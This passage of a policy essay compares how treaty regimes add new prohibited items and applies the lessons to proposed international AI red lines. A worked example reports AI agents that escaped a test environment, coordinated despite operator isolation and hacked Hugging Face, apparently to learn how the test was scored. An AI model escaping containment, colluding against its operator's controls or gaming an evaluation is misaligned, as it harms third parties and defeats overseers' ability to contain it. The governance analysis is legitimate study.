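The regulation that added the bans also delayed much of the rest of the Act. The duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III will begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI in products such as medical devices will begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission and member states were behind schedule, and the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. Legislators also softened the duty to train staff who work with AI, and gave providers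 of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark the systems' output as artificial.

EDRi saw the bans as a way to make a deregulatory bill look protective. The groups also expected companies to rush systems onto the market before the new dates for the high-risk duties, because those duties will apply to most older systems only if their makers significantly change the design.

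The postponement also reversed the practical advantage of the Commission's faster procedure. A use that the Commission added to Annex III in early 2026 would not have been subject to high-risk duties until December 2027. The two new bans needed full legislation but took effect a year earlier.

### Guidance and enforcement so far

On 2 December 2026, the day the new bans began to apply, the Commission published draft guidelines on them. Comments are open until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The guidelines will complement those on the original bans, as Sky TG24's *Deepfake sessuali e AI* (2026) reports. The Commission also published its guidance late in 2025, two days after the first bans took effect. The delay matters more this time because companies have to judge for themselves which safeguards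 are reasonable and adequate. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the bans authoritatively.

The Commission took its first enforcement step under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of "nudification" apps. App stores and search engines help people find these apps but usually neither make nor use them, so the new entries in Article 5 do not directly address their role. Such requests can lead to formal investigations and fines, but they are not findings that a company has broken the law, as Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* points out.

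National authorities and the AI Office, a part of the Commission, enforce Article 5. The AI Office alone supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and, with some exceptions, those whose makers also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Grok on X is covered on both grounds. A national authority would normally supervise a small undressing app built on another company's model. Victims and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

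Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, told Entrevue that the ban would make such images harder to create and at least force large companies to think more about safeguards. The ban is harder to enforce against smaller websites, especially those hosted outside the EU. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect. A first-day count cannot show whether the ban will work, but later counts can be compared with it.

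On the same day, 81 members of Parliament called on the Commission to investigate companies that offer or promote these apps. Many national authorities were not ready to investigate. Fifteen months after the deadline for appointing regulators under the Act, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed theirs, and appointments in eleven other countries were temporary. The Commission said it had written to the governments concerned.

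## What the six cases share and where they differ

In the six cases, counting the Stockholm and Rotterdam Conventions as one, governments took between about six months and nearly twelve years to turn a proposal into a binding rule. Two items in the table below are still undecided. The intervals run from the first proposal, or its nearest equivalent, to the decision, and from the decision to the first day it bound anyone.

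| Item and regime | Trigger | Proposed by | Expert body | Decision rule | Months to decision | Months from decision to effect | Who could stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFCs, Montreal Protocol | Growing use after limits on older gases | Micronesia and Mauritius | Technology and Economic Assessment Panel | Consensus, with a two-thirds vote possible | About 84 | 27 | Parties that did not ratify |
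| Novichok agents, Chemical Weapons Convention | Salisbury poisoning | United States, Canada, Netherlands | Scientific Advisory Board | Consensus, with a two-thirds vote possible | 13 | 6 | Nobody |
| Two nitazenes, 1961 drug convention | Laboratory findings | WHO | Expert Committee on Drug Dependence | Simple majority | About 3 | About 3 | Nobody |
| UV-328, Stockholm Convention | Evidence of persistence and spread | Switzerland | Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee | Consensus, with a three-quarters vote possible | 36 | 21 | Parties that objected or had reserved the right to ratify |
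| Carbosulfan, Rotterdam Convention | National bans | Countries with bans | Chemical Review Committee | Consensus only | About 96 | 5 | Nobody |
| Chrysotile, Rotterdam Convention | National bans | Countries with bans | Chemical Review Committee | Consensus only | Undecided since 2006 | – | – |
| Blinding lasers, weapons convention (CCW) | Weapons near deployment | Sweden and Switzerland | Meetings called by the ICRC | Consensus | About 108 | 34 | States that did not ratify |
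| Autonomous weapons, CCW | Advances in military technology | No single sponsor | Group of Governmental Experts | Consensus | Undecided since 2014 | – | – |
| AI that makes intimate images without consent, EU AI Act | Grok scandal | Spain and members of Parliament | None | Majority in Parliament, qualified majority in Council | About 4 | 5 | No member state |

The starting points are only roughly comparable. The count for carbosulfan begins with the committee's recommendation, so it leaves out the committee's work. The count for lasers begins in 1986, when two governments raised a concern, years before a text existed. The count for the two nitazenes begins with WHO's recommendation and comes to six months, but counting from the first laboratory reports would make it three years for one and five for the other.

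Six chosen cases cannot establish what causes a listing to succeed, because several possible causes occur together in each case and most of these regimes are of interest because somebody tried to add an item. Items that nobody proposed leave no record. Novichok agents were nearly in that position before 2018, and their earlier history is known only because the OPCW's advisers wrote down why they could not assess them. The cases can still contradict an explanation that is too broad.

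### The decision rule

Governments acted fastest where a majority could decide and no government could opt out. The drug commission and the EU needed about four months or less, while both undecided items are in regimes that decide by consensus. But the parties to the Montreal Protocol could have voted on HFCs at any meeting and instead negotiated for seven years. The CCW's parties agreed by consensus to ban blinding lasers, though they later failed to reach consensus on a protocol on cluster munitions.

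In *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (2007), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer studied rules that bind a state without its acceptance. He describes a trade-off in which requiring every state's consent lets the states that cause a problem stay out of the treaty, but states bound by a majority may ignore the rule because no central authority can make them obey. Helfer argues that governments can reduce this trade-off by tying the new duty to benefits that only complying members receive.

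As of 2007, the Montreal Protocol's parties had adopted every adjustment by consensus, although two-thirds of them could have outvoted the rest. Helfer reports that another legal scholar, Jutta Brunnée, found only a handful of other environmental agreements that let parties make similar changes without an opt-out, and those changes needed consensus. Helfer concluded that environmental treaties had bound states without their acceptance only where the parties already largely agreed, and nobody had yet tried this where they were deeply divided.

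Two later votes partly test Helfer's trade-off. In 2015 the Stockholm parties outvoted India on the wood preservative pentachlorophenol, but India had a right to stay out. In 2018 OPCW members outvoted Russia and others on who should investigate chemical attacks in Syria. The losing side could not opt out and kept calling the decision illegitimate, which is the kind of resistance the trade-off would lead one to expect.

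Most governments avoid such conflicts by writing treaties that let them keep control over later changes. Of 491 amendment procedures in environmental agreements signed up to 2015, just over half give every party a veto over adopting an amendment. Only 30 let a majority change the rules for all parties, so a party that disagrees can avoid the change only by leaving the treaty. Agreements with amendment procedures had changed 1.42 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those without, but governments probably include such procedures in the treaties they expect to change.

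Political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues in *The Continent of International Law* (2016), drawing on a random sample of 234 agreements, that states choose a treaty's clauses to suit the problem they face. If she is right, the decision rule depends partly on how much governments expect to lose. They may accept majority votes on illicit drugs because few of them want to protect the trade, and insist on consensus for weapons because they want to keep some. Giving the CCW the drug commission's voting rule would then not make it act as quickly, since states that value autonomous weapons might leave.

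Powerful states can also apply pressure outside the meeting. In April 2025 governments at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, approved draft rules to charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions above set limits. The United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed a global fee, and that October governments voted to postpone adoption for a year. They delayed the decision again in December 2026, WSOC-TV reported in *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

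The legal procedure has a more consistent effect after the decision to add an item than before it. HFC limits and the laser ban needed ratification and took 27 and 34 months to bind anyone. Novichok agents, nitazenes, carbosulfan and the EU's new ban didn't need ratification and took three to six months. UV-328 didn't need it either but took 21 months, including twelve in which parties could object. Opt-outs also leave states with different duties under the same treaty. By the early 2020s, Australia had accepted none of the chemicals added to the Stockholm Convention's original twelve, India had accepted eight and China eleven.

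### A check from the treaty on dumping at sea

The 1996 London Protocol bans all dumping of waste at sea except for materials on a short list. In November 2006 the parties added carbon dioxide for storage under the seabed to that list by amending an annex. An annex amendment binds each party after 100 days unless that party declares that it cannot accept the change. This one took effect in February 2007.

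In October 2013 the parties adopted an amendment to the treaty's main text on marine geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale intervention in the sea, for example to counter climate change. One method is ocean fertilisation, in which ships scatter iron or other nutrients so that plankton grow and take up carbon dioxide. Amendments to the main text take effect sixty days after two-thirds of the parties have accepted them, and only for those that accept, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol*.

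In June 2016, the United Kingdom became the first state to accept the 2013 amendment (Marine Link, *UK First to Accept Marine Geoengineering Amendments*, 2016). By 2025, twelve years after adoption, IMO's *Marine geoengineering* listed nine acceptances: Australia, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. The Protocol has more than fifty parties, so the amendment needs at least 34 acceptances.

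This pair does not isolate the effect of the procedure, because the 2006 change permitted something and the 2013 amendment restricts something. A 2009 amendment helps to separate the two factors. In it, the parties agreed to let countries export carbon dioxide for storage under the seabed, which loosens a rule and imposes no new limit on parties that do not want to export. Yet it was still waiting for acceptances in 2025, when IMO encouraged parties to ratify it, according to IEAGHG's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (2025). Ratification itself therefore seems to cause much of the delay. Few governments have an urgent reason to take a minor treaty change through their legislatures, even when they support it. Since 2019, states that want to export have been able to apply the 2009 amendment provisionally, which gives them less reason to press others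 to ratify it.

Meanwhile the parties have regulated geoengineering by other means. In 2008 they resolved that ocean fertilisation should not be allowed except for legitimate research. According to Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025), on marine carbon dioxide removal, the parties treat deployment as dumping, but research may fall outside that definition if it meets certain conditions. In October 2026, according to PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026), they adopted frameworks for judging research proposals on three methods: fertilisation, adding alkaline substances to seawater, and sinking plant matter to store its carbon.

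Scholars have seen the same practice elsewhere. Churchill and Ulfstein, in *Autonomous institutional arrangements in multilateral environmental agreements* (2000), describe how conferences of parties develop the content of their treaties and monitor compliance, often with innovative powers. Krisch (2013) found only limited pressure on the consent rule in formal treaty-making, because governments had turned to informal institutions instead. The London Protocol also shows a drawback of this practice. Regulators can choose to follow its frameworks, but the binding regime the parties designed, with its own list for new geoengineering methods, has no legal force. That list so far contains only fertilisation, so the parties would have to extend it to cover the other two methods even after the amendment took effect.

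### Shocking events

Governments can move quickly after an attack or a scandal. Three governments formally proposed listing Novichok agents seven months after the Salisbury attack, though none had done so in the previous two decades. Spain proposed a ban on AI-made intimate images within about two months of the Grok scandal.

An example from outside these cases was faster still. Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which obliged every UN member state to act against the financing of terrorism. Helfer points out that the Council took the main provisions from a treaty that only four countries had ratified.

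In each of these cases, governments already had a text or procedure they could use. The Council had a finished treaty text, the EU had a bill under negotiation, and the Chemical Weapons Convention had a procedure with fixed deadlines. The use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 was also a shock, but the CCW's parties would not open negotiations on limits. Willing states wrote their own treaty, which took 15 months from declaration to adoption and another 26 to enter into force.

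A shock does not guarantee a new listing, even in a regime that has just responded to one. The poisoning of Alexei Navalny in 2020 involved an unlisted nerve agent, and the parties have not added it. A shock is not necessary either, since HFCs and UV-328 were listed without one. Still, the lack of a shock may be hindering the listing of chrysotile. Asbestos diseases usually appear decades after exposure, so the deaths never form a single event that ministers have to answer for.

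### Substitutes

A ban costs less when the banned item can be replaced. Helfer notes that the large producers of ozone-depleting chemicals had developed affordable substitutes, which made it easier for governments to tighten the ozone rules. Substitutes were also available for many uses of HFCs when governments limited them. For UV-328, the information about substitutes was wrong. The airline industry said that it was already moving to them, and the parties later had to reopen the listing.

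Chrysotile does not fit this explanation. Buyers have alternatives, since builders in countries that have banned asbestos use other materials. But the most important objectors are exporters, and substitutes for asbestos cement do not replace a Kazakh mine's income. Likewise, countries that used two pesticides eventually let the Rotterdam parties list them in 2025, while producers kept blocking most of the other candidates.

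For nitazenes, Novichok agents and undressing apps, the question of substitutes hardly arose, because no government claimed to need the product.

### Money and delay for reluctant states

The HFC negotiators won over reluctant countries with later schedules and payments from the Multilateral Fund. The Stockholm parties use exemptions for much the same purpose. But governments listed Novichok agents and banned blinding lasers without paying anyone, so adding an item does not always require payments.

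More time helps only with states that object to the cost or speed of a ban. The CCW's draft protocol on cluster munitions offered years of delay to the states that held most of the stocks, but states that wanted a stricter rule rejected it.

Access to trade can be an incentive alongside money. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* analyses 647 environmental agreements and finds that those with provisions restricting economic activity tend to have more amendments. The paper's explanation is that such provisions help interest groups press for new commitments and give companies in non-member countries a reason to want their governments to join. The link may also arise because agreements that restrict commerce usually deal with products, and companies keep bringing out new ones, so these agreements would need more amendments in any case.

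The Montreal Protocol combines payments with bans on trade with countries outside the treaty. Helfer recounts that its parties also stripped Mauritania of its developing-country status, and the help that came with it, for failing to comply.

Decisions generally took longer when a government with a say in them stood to lose a lawful industry or a weapon it valued, and this pattern fits the table better than any of these four explanations. No government defended nitazenes or undressing apps, and none admitted to having Novichok weapons. Decisions on those items took three to thirteen months. Governments did defend HFCs, carbosulfan, chrysotile and autonomous weapons, and each of those decisions took at least seven years or is still pending. Blinding lasers fit less well, because the United States gave up its resistance shortly before the ban, and much of the nine years passed before formal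 negotiations. The pattern comes from the same cases it is meant to explain, so it would need testing on others. It also explains little about what happens after a decision, such as the stalling of the London Protocol's export amendment.

### How a ban can create the next candidate

A company that obeys a ban looks for a lawful replacement, which may turn out to be harmful in another way. The ozone treaty's parties limited CFCs, then the HCFCs that replaced them, then the HFCs that replaced both. The first proposal to control HFCs came seventeen years after the first controls on HCFCs, and agreement took another seven years. The Stockholm parties listed short-chain chlorinated paraffins in 2017 and medium-chain ones, which have many similar uses, eight years later.

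People evading a ban look for an unlisted relative of the banned item, and they work faster than the listing process. In Estonia, other nitazenes replaced isotonitazene about a year after its international listing. For the four listed nitazenes whose dates of first detection are known, listing came two, three, three and five years after detection, an average of just over three. The formal procedure takes only about six months of that, so speeding up the vote would help much less than getting new drugs reviewed sooner.

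The two kinds of substitution can also have opposite effects on harm. HFC-134a does less harm per tonne than the CFC-12 it replaced, but it became a problem because its use kept growing. Drug makers have no comparable reason to choose a safer substitute. Stronger drugs are easier to smuggle because the same number of doses fits in a smaller package. Some nitazenes are stronger than fentanyl.

Governments can make evasion harder by listing whole families of related chemicals, but makers can then switch to a different family, as they may have done when they moved from fentanyl's relatives to nitazenes. A rule based on purpose or result is harder to evade this way. A new nerve agent is illegal as a weapon under the Chemical Weapons Convention whatever its structure, and the maker of an undressing app cannot escape the EU's ban by switching to another kind of image generator.

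Under such rules, makers instead look for products just outside the definition. Protocol IV covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies could still buy dazzlers.

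## Could an international list of AI red lines take in new capabilities?

By December 2026, no treaty listed AI capabilities that its parties had to prohibit. The EU's list of banned practices, which grew in July, applies only in the EU. Campaigners and scientists had proposed international lists, researchers had drafted treaties, and governments had signed several non-binding declarations.

### Proposals for a list

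Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on red lines, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including a former head of the OPCW and the chief scientist of OpenAI.

The organisers do not endorse a particular list and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Some of their examples concern uses of AI, such as letting it decide on a nuclear launch or score citizens by their behaviour. Others concern what a system can do, such as copying itself without human authorisation or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. The organisers report that six subjects came up independently at every workshop they held: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of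 control; hacking; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines proposes a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee it. Neither the Call nor its published answers to questions include a procedure for adding items. A few of the example prohibitions would partly adjust without being amended. One covers AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, so the limit would move as defenders improved.

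An earlier list came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) followed a March meeting in Beijing. The scientists said no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or mislead its designers or regulators about any of these. These five lines are closer to general clauses than to a schedule of named items. The group asked for testing methods that keep pace with AI but did not set out a way to add a sixth line. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists called for specific, verifiable red lines and an international body to coordinate safety authorities.

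### Rules for changes in draft treaties

Some researchers have written whole treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention to halt dangerous AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) include detailed rules for changing their draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that argues that AI far more capable than people could lead to human extinction.

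The MIRI draft limits the computing power used for training, the process that gives an AI model its abilities. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². These thresholds would go out of date if research continued, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year.

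At that rate, a developer who stayed within the limit could, after two years, match a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train today. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, openly released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁴, so a developer could match it within the limit after about eighteen months. The draft therefore also bans research that makes training more efficient, and it lets officials change the limits.

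Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could immediately change the computing limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of banned research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China, and either could veto any change. Scher and colleagues kept the Council small so that fewer governments would have to agree.

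The draft also uses a reverse list, like the London Protocol's rule on dumping at sea. Training above the lower limit may use only techniques that the technical body has approved. Developers could not use an unforeseen technique until the body approved it, so delays in updating this list would favour caution.

Nearly all of these rules concern the making of new AI, so they would do much less about new behaviour in models that companies had already trained. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether someone is creating a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing something dangerous. They argue that governments need to stop AI development before anyone has trained a dangerous system.

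### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Governments have accepted a few individual limits, which the organisers of the Global Call cite as precedents. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a non-binding recommendation that calls for banning AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature that September, is a binding treaty, but it sets general duties to protect human rights and democracy and does not single out particular technologies.

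In February 2026, dozens of states, including the United States and China, signed a declaration in New Delhi. Critics found it too generic to protect the public, according to AFP's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. The call, which concerns the most capable AI models of their time, invites UN members to consider a new international body. The body could write standards, make verification possible, and convene governments whenever an AI system passes a set capability threshold. That last task comes closest to an update mechanism, since a new danger could trigger a meeting. But the leaders did not define the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*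 (2026) points out. Neither the United States nor China was among the 22 original endorsers.

Companies as well as states signed the Paris Call of 9 November, which the French presidency published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The full text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine states, including France, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The governments of the United States and China had not signed, nor had Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

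The Paris Call contains no list of prohibited capabilities and no procedure for making one. The signatories promise evaluation methods that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities", which would update the tests but not settle what should happen after a bad result. Developers also promise to build in ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use.

The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format and to share timely information on serious incidents. Both promises would help a later treaty, because a government that proposed a new red line would have the kind of evidence the OPCW's advisers lacked on Novichok agents.

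Nobody can enforce these promises. The French communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, 2026). CeSIA, one of the two organisers of the Global Call, complained that the text lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to the contents but told Global News that the promises would never work without regulators to follow them up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

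The organisers of the Global Call set a modest minimum goal for the end of 2026, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers opening them. The Paris Call is a joint statement by willing governments, but it does not open negotiations. The next opportunity may be the G20, where the United Kingdom wants AI to feature prominently during its 2027 presidency.

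### How developers revise their own lists

AI companies change their own lists much faster than any treaty body. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, first appeared in December 2023. It tracked hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability of models to act on their own. In April 2025 OpenAI published a new version with five criteria for tracking a capability:

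- someone can describe a plausible way in which it would lead to severe harm;
- tests can measure it;
- the harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- the harm is new, in that people could not cause it in the same way with older tools;
- the harm would be immediate, or nobody could undo it.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked list in the same revision, saying it would deal with the subject in other ways, such as by restricting the use of its products in political campaigns. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list, the Frontier Safety Framework. The new entry covers models that people could misuse to substantially change others' beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

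The two companies had much the same evidence and reached nearly opposite decisions within half a year. Because neither needed anyone else's consent, each could add items to its list quickly and remove them just as easily. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention stayed unchanged for 23 years, but no single party could remove a chemical whose listing had become inconvenient. A treaty could let a small body add items quickly but require a larger majority to remove them.

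The experience of OpenAI and DeepMind also shows that workable descriptions of new risks can be written within months, so drafting is not the slow part. Governments could copy these descriptions. The Global Call's organisers propose something similar, asking governments to harmonise and strengthen the companies' definitions.

### How a capability differs from a chemical

A nerve agent has a structure whether or not anyone has tested it, so two competent laboratories with the same sample should identify the same chemical. But an AI capability appears only when someone runs the system on a task, and the result depends on the instructions, the tools the system can use, how long it runs and how many copies work together. A tester who sees no dangerous behaviour may have asked in the wrong way.

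Chemists can list whole families of chemicals because related structures often have related effects. AI developers can't group models by their internal structure in the same way. As Scher and colleagues explain, automated training sets hundreds of billions of numbers or more inside a model, and nobody can tell from those numbers how the model will act in a situation unlike its training. A list of AI red lines therefore has to define a family of capabilities by what systems do, as the draft on autonomous weapons does.

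A system can also gain a capability after officials have tested it, for example if its owner connects it to a new tool or runs a thousand copies where the testers ran one. By contrast, a chemical that has passed through customs remains the same chemical even if the buyer buys more of it.

Inspectors can weigh a stock of poison and watch workers destroy it. A trained model is a computer file that its owner can easily copy, so inspectors who watch one copy being deleted can't tell from that whether others remain.

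The computing power used to train AI is the closest counterpart to a chemical. Chips are physical objects, and the most advanced ones come from very few factories. The limits in the MIRI draft work like controls on drug ingredients, which regulate the inputs when the product itself is hard to find. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, however, because two models trained with the same amount can have very different abilities.

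### A worked example: agents that coordinate without permission

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, as The Straits Times reports in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, reported in August that OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

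None of the Global Call's examples clearly covers this. Its example on hacking concerns the uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, but OpenAI had not released these agents. The IDAIS line on cyberattacks would apply if the losses were serious enough. Neither list mentions agents that cooperate when their operator has tried to keep them separate.

Suppose a treaty listing AI red lines had been in force that month without such an item. A government could have proposed adding a named capability, a family of capabilities or a ban based on purpose. The wordings below are invented.

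| Draft entry | Would it cover the July attack? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Named capability: "the ability of 1,000 or more AI agents to exchange messages through a channel that their operator has not approved" | Yes | Misses 999 agents, or agents that coordinate without messages |
| Family: "any coordination between AI agents that their operators have not authorised, whatever the number, channel or model" | Yes | Catches harmless cases, such as two scheduling assistants that settle on their own date format |
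| Purpose-based ban: "using AI agents to gain access to computers, money or weapons without the owner's permission" | Probably not | Depends on what the operator intended |

The number of agents in the named entry is arbitrary, and a better model might do the same damage with fifty. Testing for the capability would also be expensive, because an inspector would have to run at least a thousand agents to see whether they found a way to communicate.

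The family entry avoids the number but depends on the word "authorised". People usually give agents a goal and leave the steps to them, so operators have not explicitly approved most of what their agents do. Governments would need exemptions, and an obvious one would be for research and testing. But the July agents were taking a test, so this exemption would have excused the event that prompted the listing unless it covered only tests that the operator had securely contained.

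The failure of the purpose-based ban is the most surprising, because the general-purpose criterion is the part of the Chemical Weapons Convention that best handled unforeseen poisons. Under that criterion, whether a chemical is banned depends on what its holder intends to do with it. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, and a rule about people's purposes would not cover an attack that the agents chose themselves.

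The EU faced a similar problem with image generators and solved it by also banning systems that foreseeably produce the forbidden result without adequate safeguards. Drafters could extend the purpose-based entry in the same way by adding "or running AI agents without adequate safeguards against their doing so". This version could cover the July attack if OpenAI should have foreseen it. After July, no large developer could easily claim that such an attack was unforeseeable. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models hacked other organisations during testing.

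OpenAI's own criteria would not necessarily put the item on a list. The attack proves that the danger is plausible, but it fell far short of causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Whether the danger is new is debatable, since criminals have long controlled large networks of hijacked computers, though those computers could not plan. OpenAI's framework also has research categories for capabilities that might cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. An international list could include a similar group, so that testing could begin before governments agreed on a ban.

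### The Novichok and Kigali timetables

Three governments proposed listing Novichok agents 226 days after the Salisbury attack, and the listing took effect 600 days later. If the response to the Hugging Face attack, which began on 11 July 2026, followed the same timeline, a government would propose the new entry in late February 2027 and it would take effect in mid-October 2028. If nobody objected, the entry could take effect in February 2028, about a year after the proposal.

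The Kigali timetable is far longer. From the same proposal date, a negotiation as long as the one on HFCs would end in early 2034, and the amendment would enter into force in spring 2036, but only for states that had ratified it. If the parties also copied Kigali's delayed start dates, most developing countries would face their first limit in 2041 and the last group in 2045.

These delays can be compared with the growth in the length of task that AI can complete. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and records the longest tasks that a model completes 50 per cent of the time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, estimated in May 2026 that the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time doubles every 4.2 months. In June, the AI company Anthropic estimated a doubling time of about four months.

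METR's own figures from January 2026 are 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The table shows how many times longer the tasks would become during each delay.

| Delay from proposal to effect | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months, as for two nitazenes | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 12 months, the chemical weapons procedure without an objection | 3.6 | 8 | 17 |
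| 600 days, as for Novichok agents | 8 | 30 | 107 |

If a model could complete a two-hour task when a government proposed a listing, and task length doubled every four months, its successors could complete tasks of about 60 hours by the time a Novichok-style listing took effect. Over the Kigali timetable, task length would double nearly 28 times, turning a one-hour task into one of more than 25,000 years. That figure shows only that the trend cannot sensibly be extended over the time an ordinary treaty amendment takes.

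The shorter calculations are also uncertain. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks, and the best models had reached that point by spring 2026. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The tasks are mostly in software, and they don't measure how well agents cooperate or how much harm they could do. The doubling time may also lengthen. The table is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous groups of agents will be in 2028, but it gives good reason to doubt that an entry based on the agents of July 2026 would still describe the problem then.

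### Ways to shorten the delay

A general clause in the main text could cover new capabilities from the start, leaving the list to settle details such as tests and reports. Article I of the MIRI draft, for example, commits parties not to engage in or permit activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues avoid tying their definition of AI to today's machine learning because they expect researchers would otherwise move to methods outside it, as drug makers move to unlisted molecules.

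Governments would find such a clause harder to apply than the ban on chemical weapons. Few people would dispute that a nerve agent smeared in an English city was a weapon, but competent researchers disagree about which work leads to superintelligence. The draft partly addresses this problem by presuming that anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without permission intends to create superintelligence. An accuser then does not have to prove intent, but the presumption applies only where the treaty has already set a limit.

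A clause requiring adequate safeguards seems more workable for AI agents, because officials could compare a developer's safeguards with those of other developers. But companies would be unsure what is legal until somebody published examples, and governments would probably interpret the clause in ways that suited their own companies.

That is one task for a standing panel of experts, and settling disputes over tests is another. The drug treaties are a good model because they let WHO start a listing itself. METR's report came out about six weeks after the July attack, which shows that outside experts can work quickly when they have the evidence. But most of that evidence belongs to companies. The Paris Call commits developers to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a company can argue that a particular test is neither. A panel would need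 a right of access that companies could not refuse.

Even with access, governments may not accept the same tests. Libnanews reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that states could monitor models in different ways. Delegates to the Stockholm Convention reopened its experts' advice even though the experts have numerical tests for how long a chemical lasts.

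The lack of substitutes is a weaker objection to this item than to others, because companies could still run large groups of agents if the agents communicated only through channels the operator could see. The objection is much stronger against limits on training. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up beneficial uses of AI and impose costs on industry. They would exempt applications such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but no substitute exists for a more capable general model.

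Systems already in use are a more serious problem. The Stockholm parties could exempt UV-328 in replacement parts because the old machines would eventually wear out, but AI models do not wear out. If agents that many people could download proved able to coordinate secretly, exempting existing copies would leave the whole danger in place, and a ban on them would be almost impossible to enforce. The Paris signatories acknowledge the related risk that users remove the safeguards from openly released models, but they promise only to recognise the importance of addressing it.

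A red line against running large groups of AI agents would be somewhat easier to police because running a thousand capable agents at once takes a good deal of hardware, probably more than most private users own. Officials who already monitored large chip clusters, as the MIRI draft requires, could start by looking for such groups there. They would miss smaller groups, which may do more damage as models improve.

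Provisional listing would let officials restrict a capability for a short period while governments decided, before copies had spread too far. The 1961 drug convention and US law already allow this for drugs. The 30-day period in the MIRI draft looks too short. None of the six regimes has decided on a listing that quickly, and even the nitazenes took about three months from WHO's recommendation to the vote. Keeping the provisional restriction in place until the final decision would prevent a lapse, but it would also give governments that liked the restriction a reason to delay.

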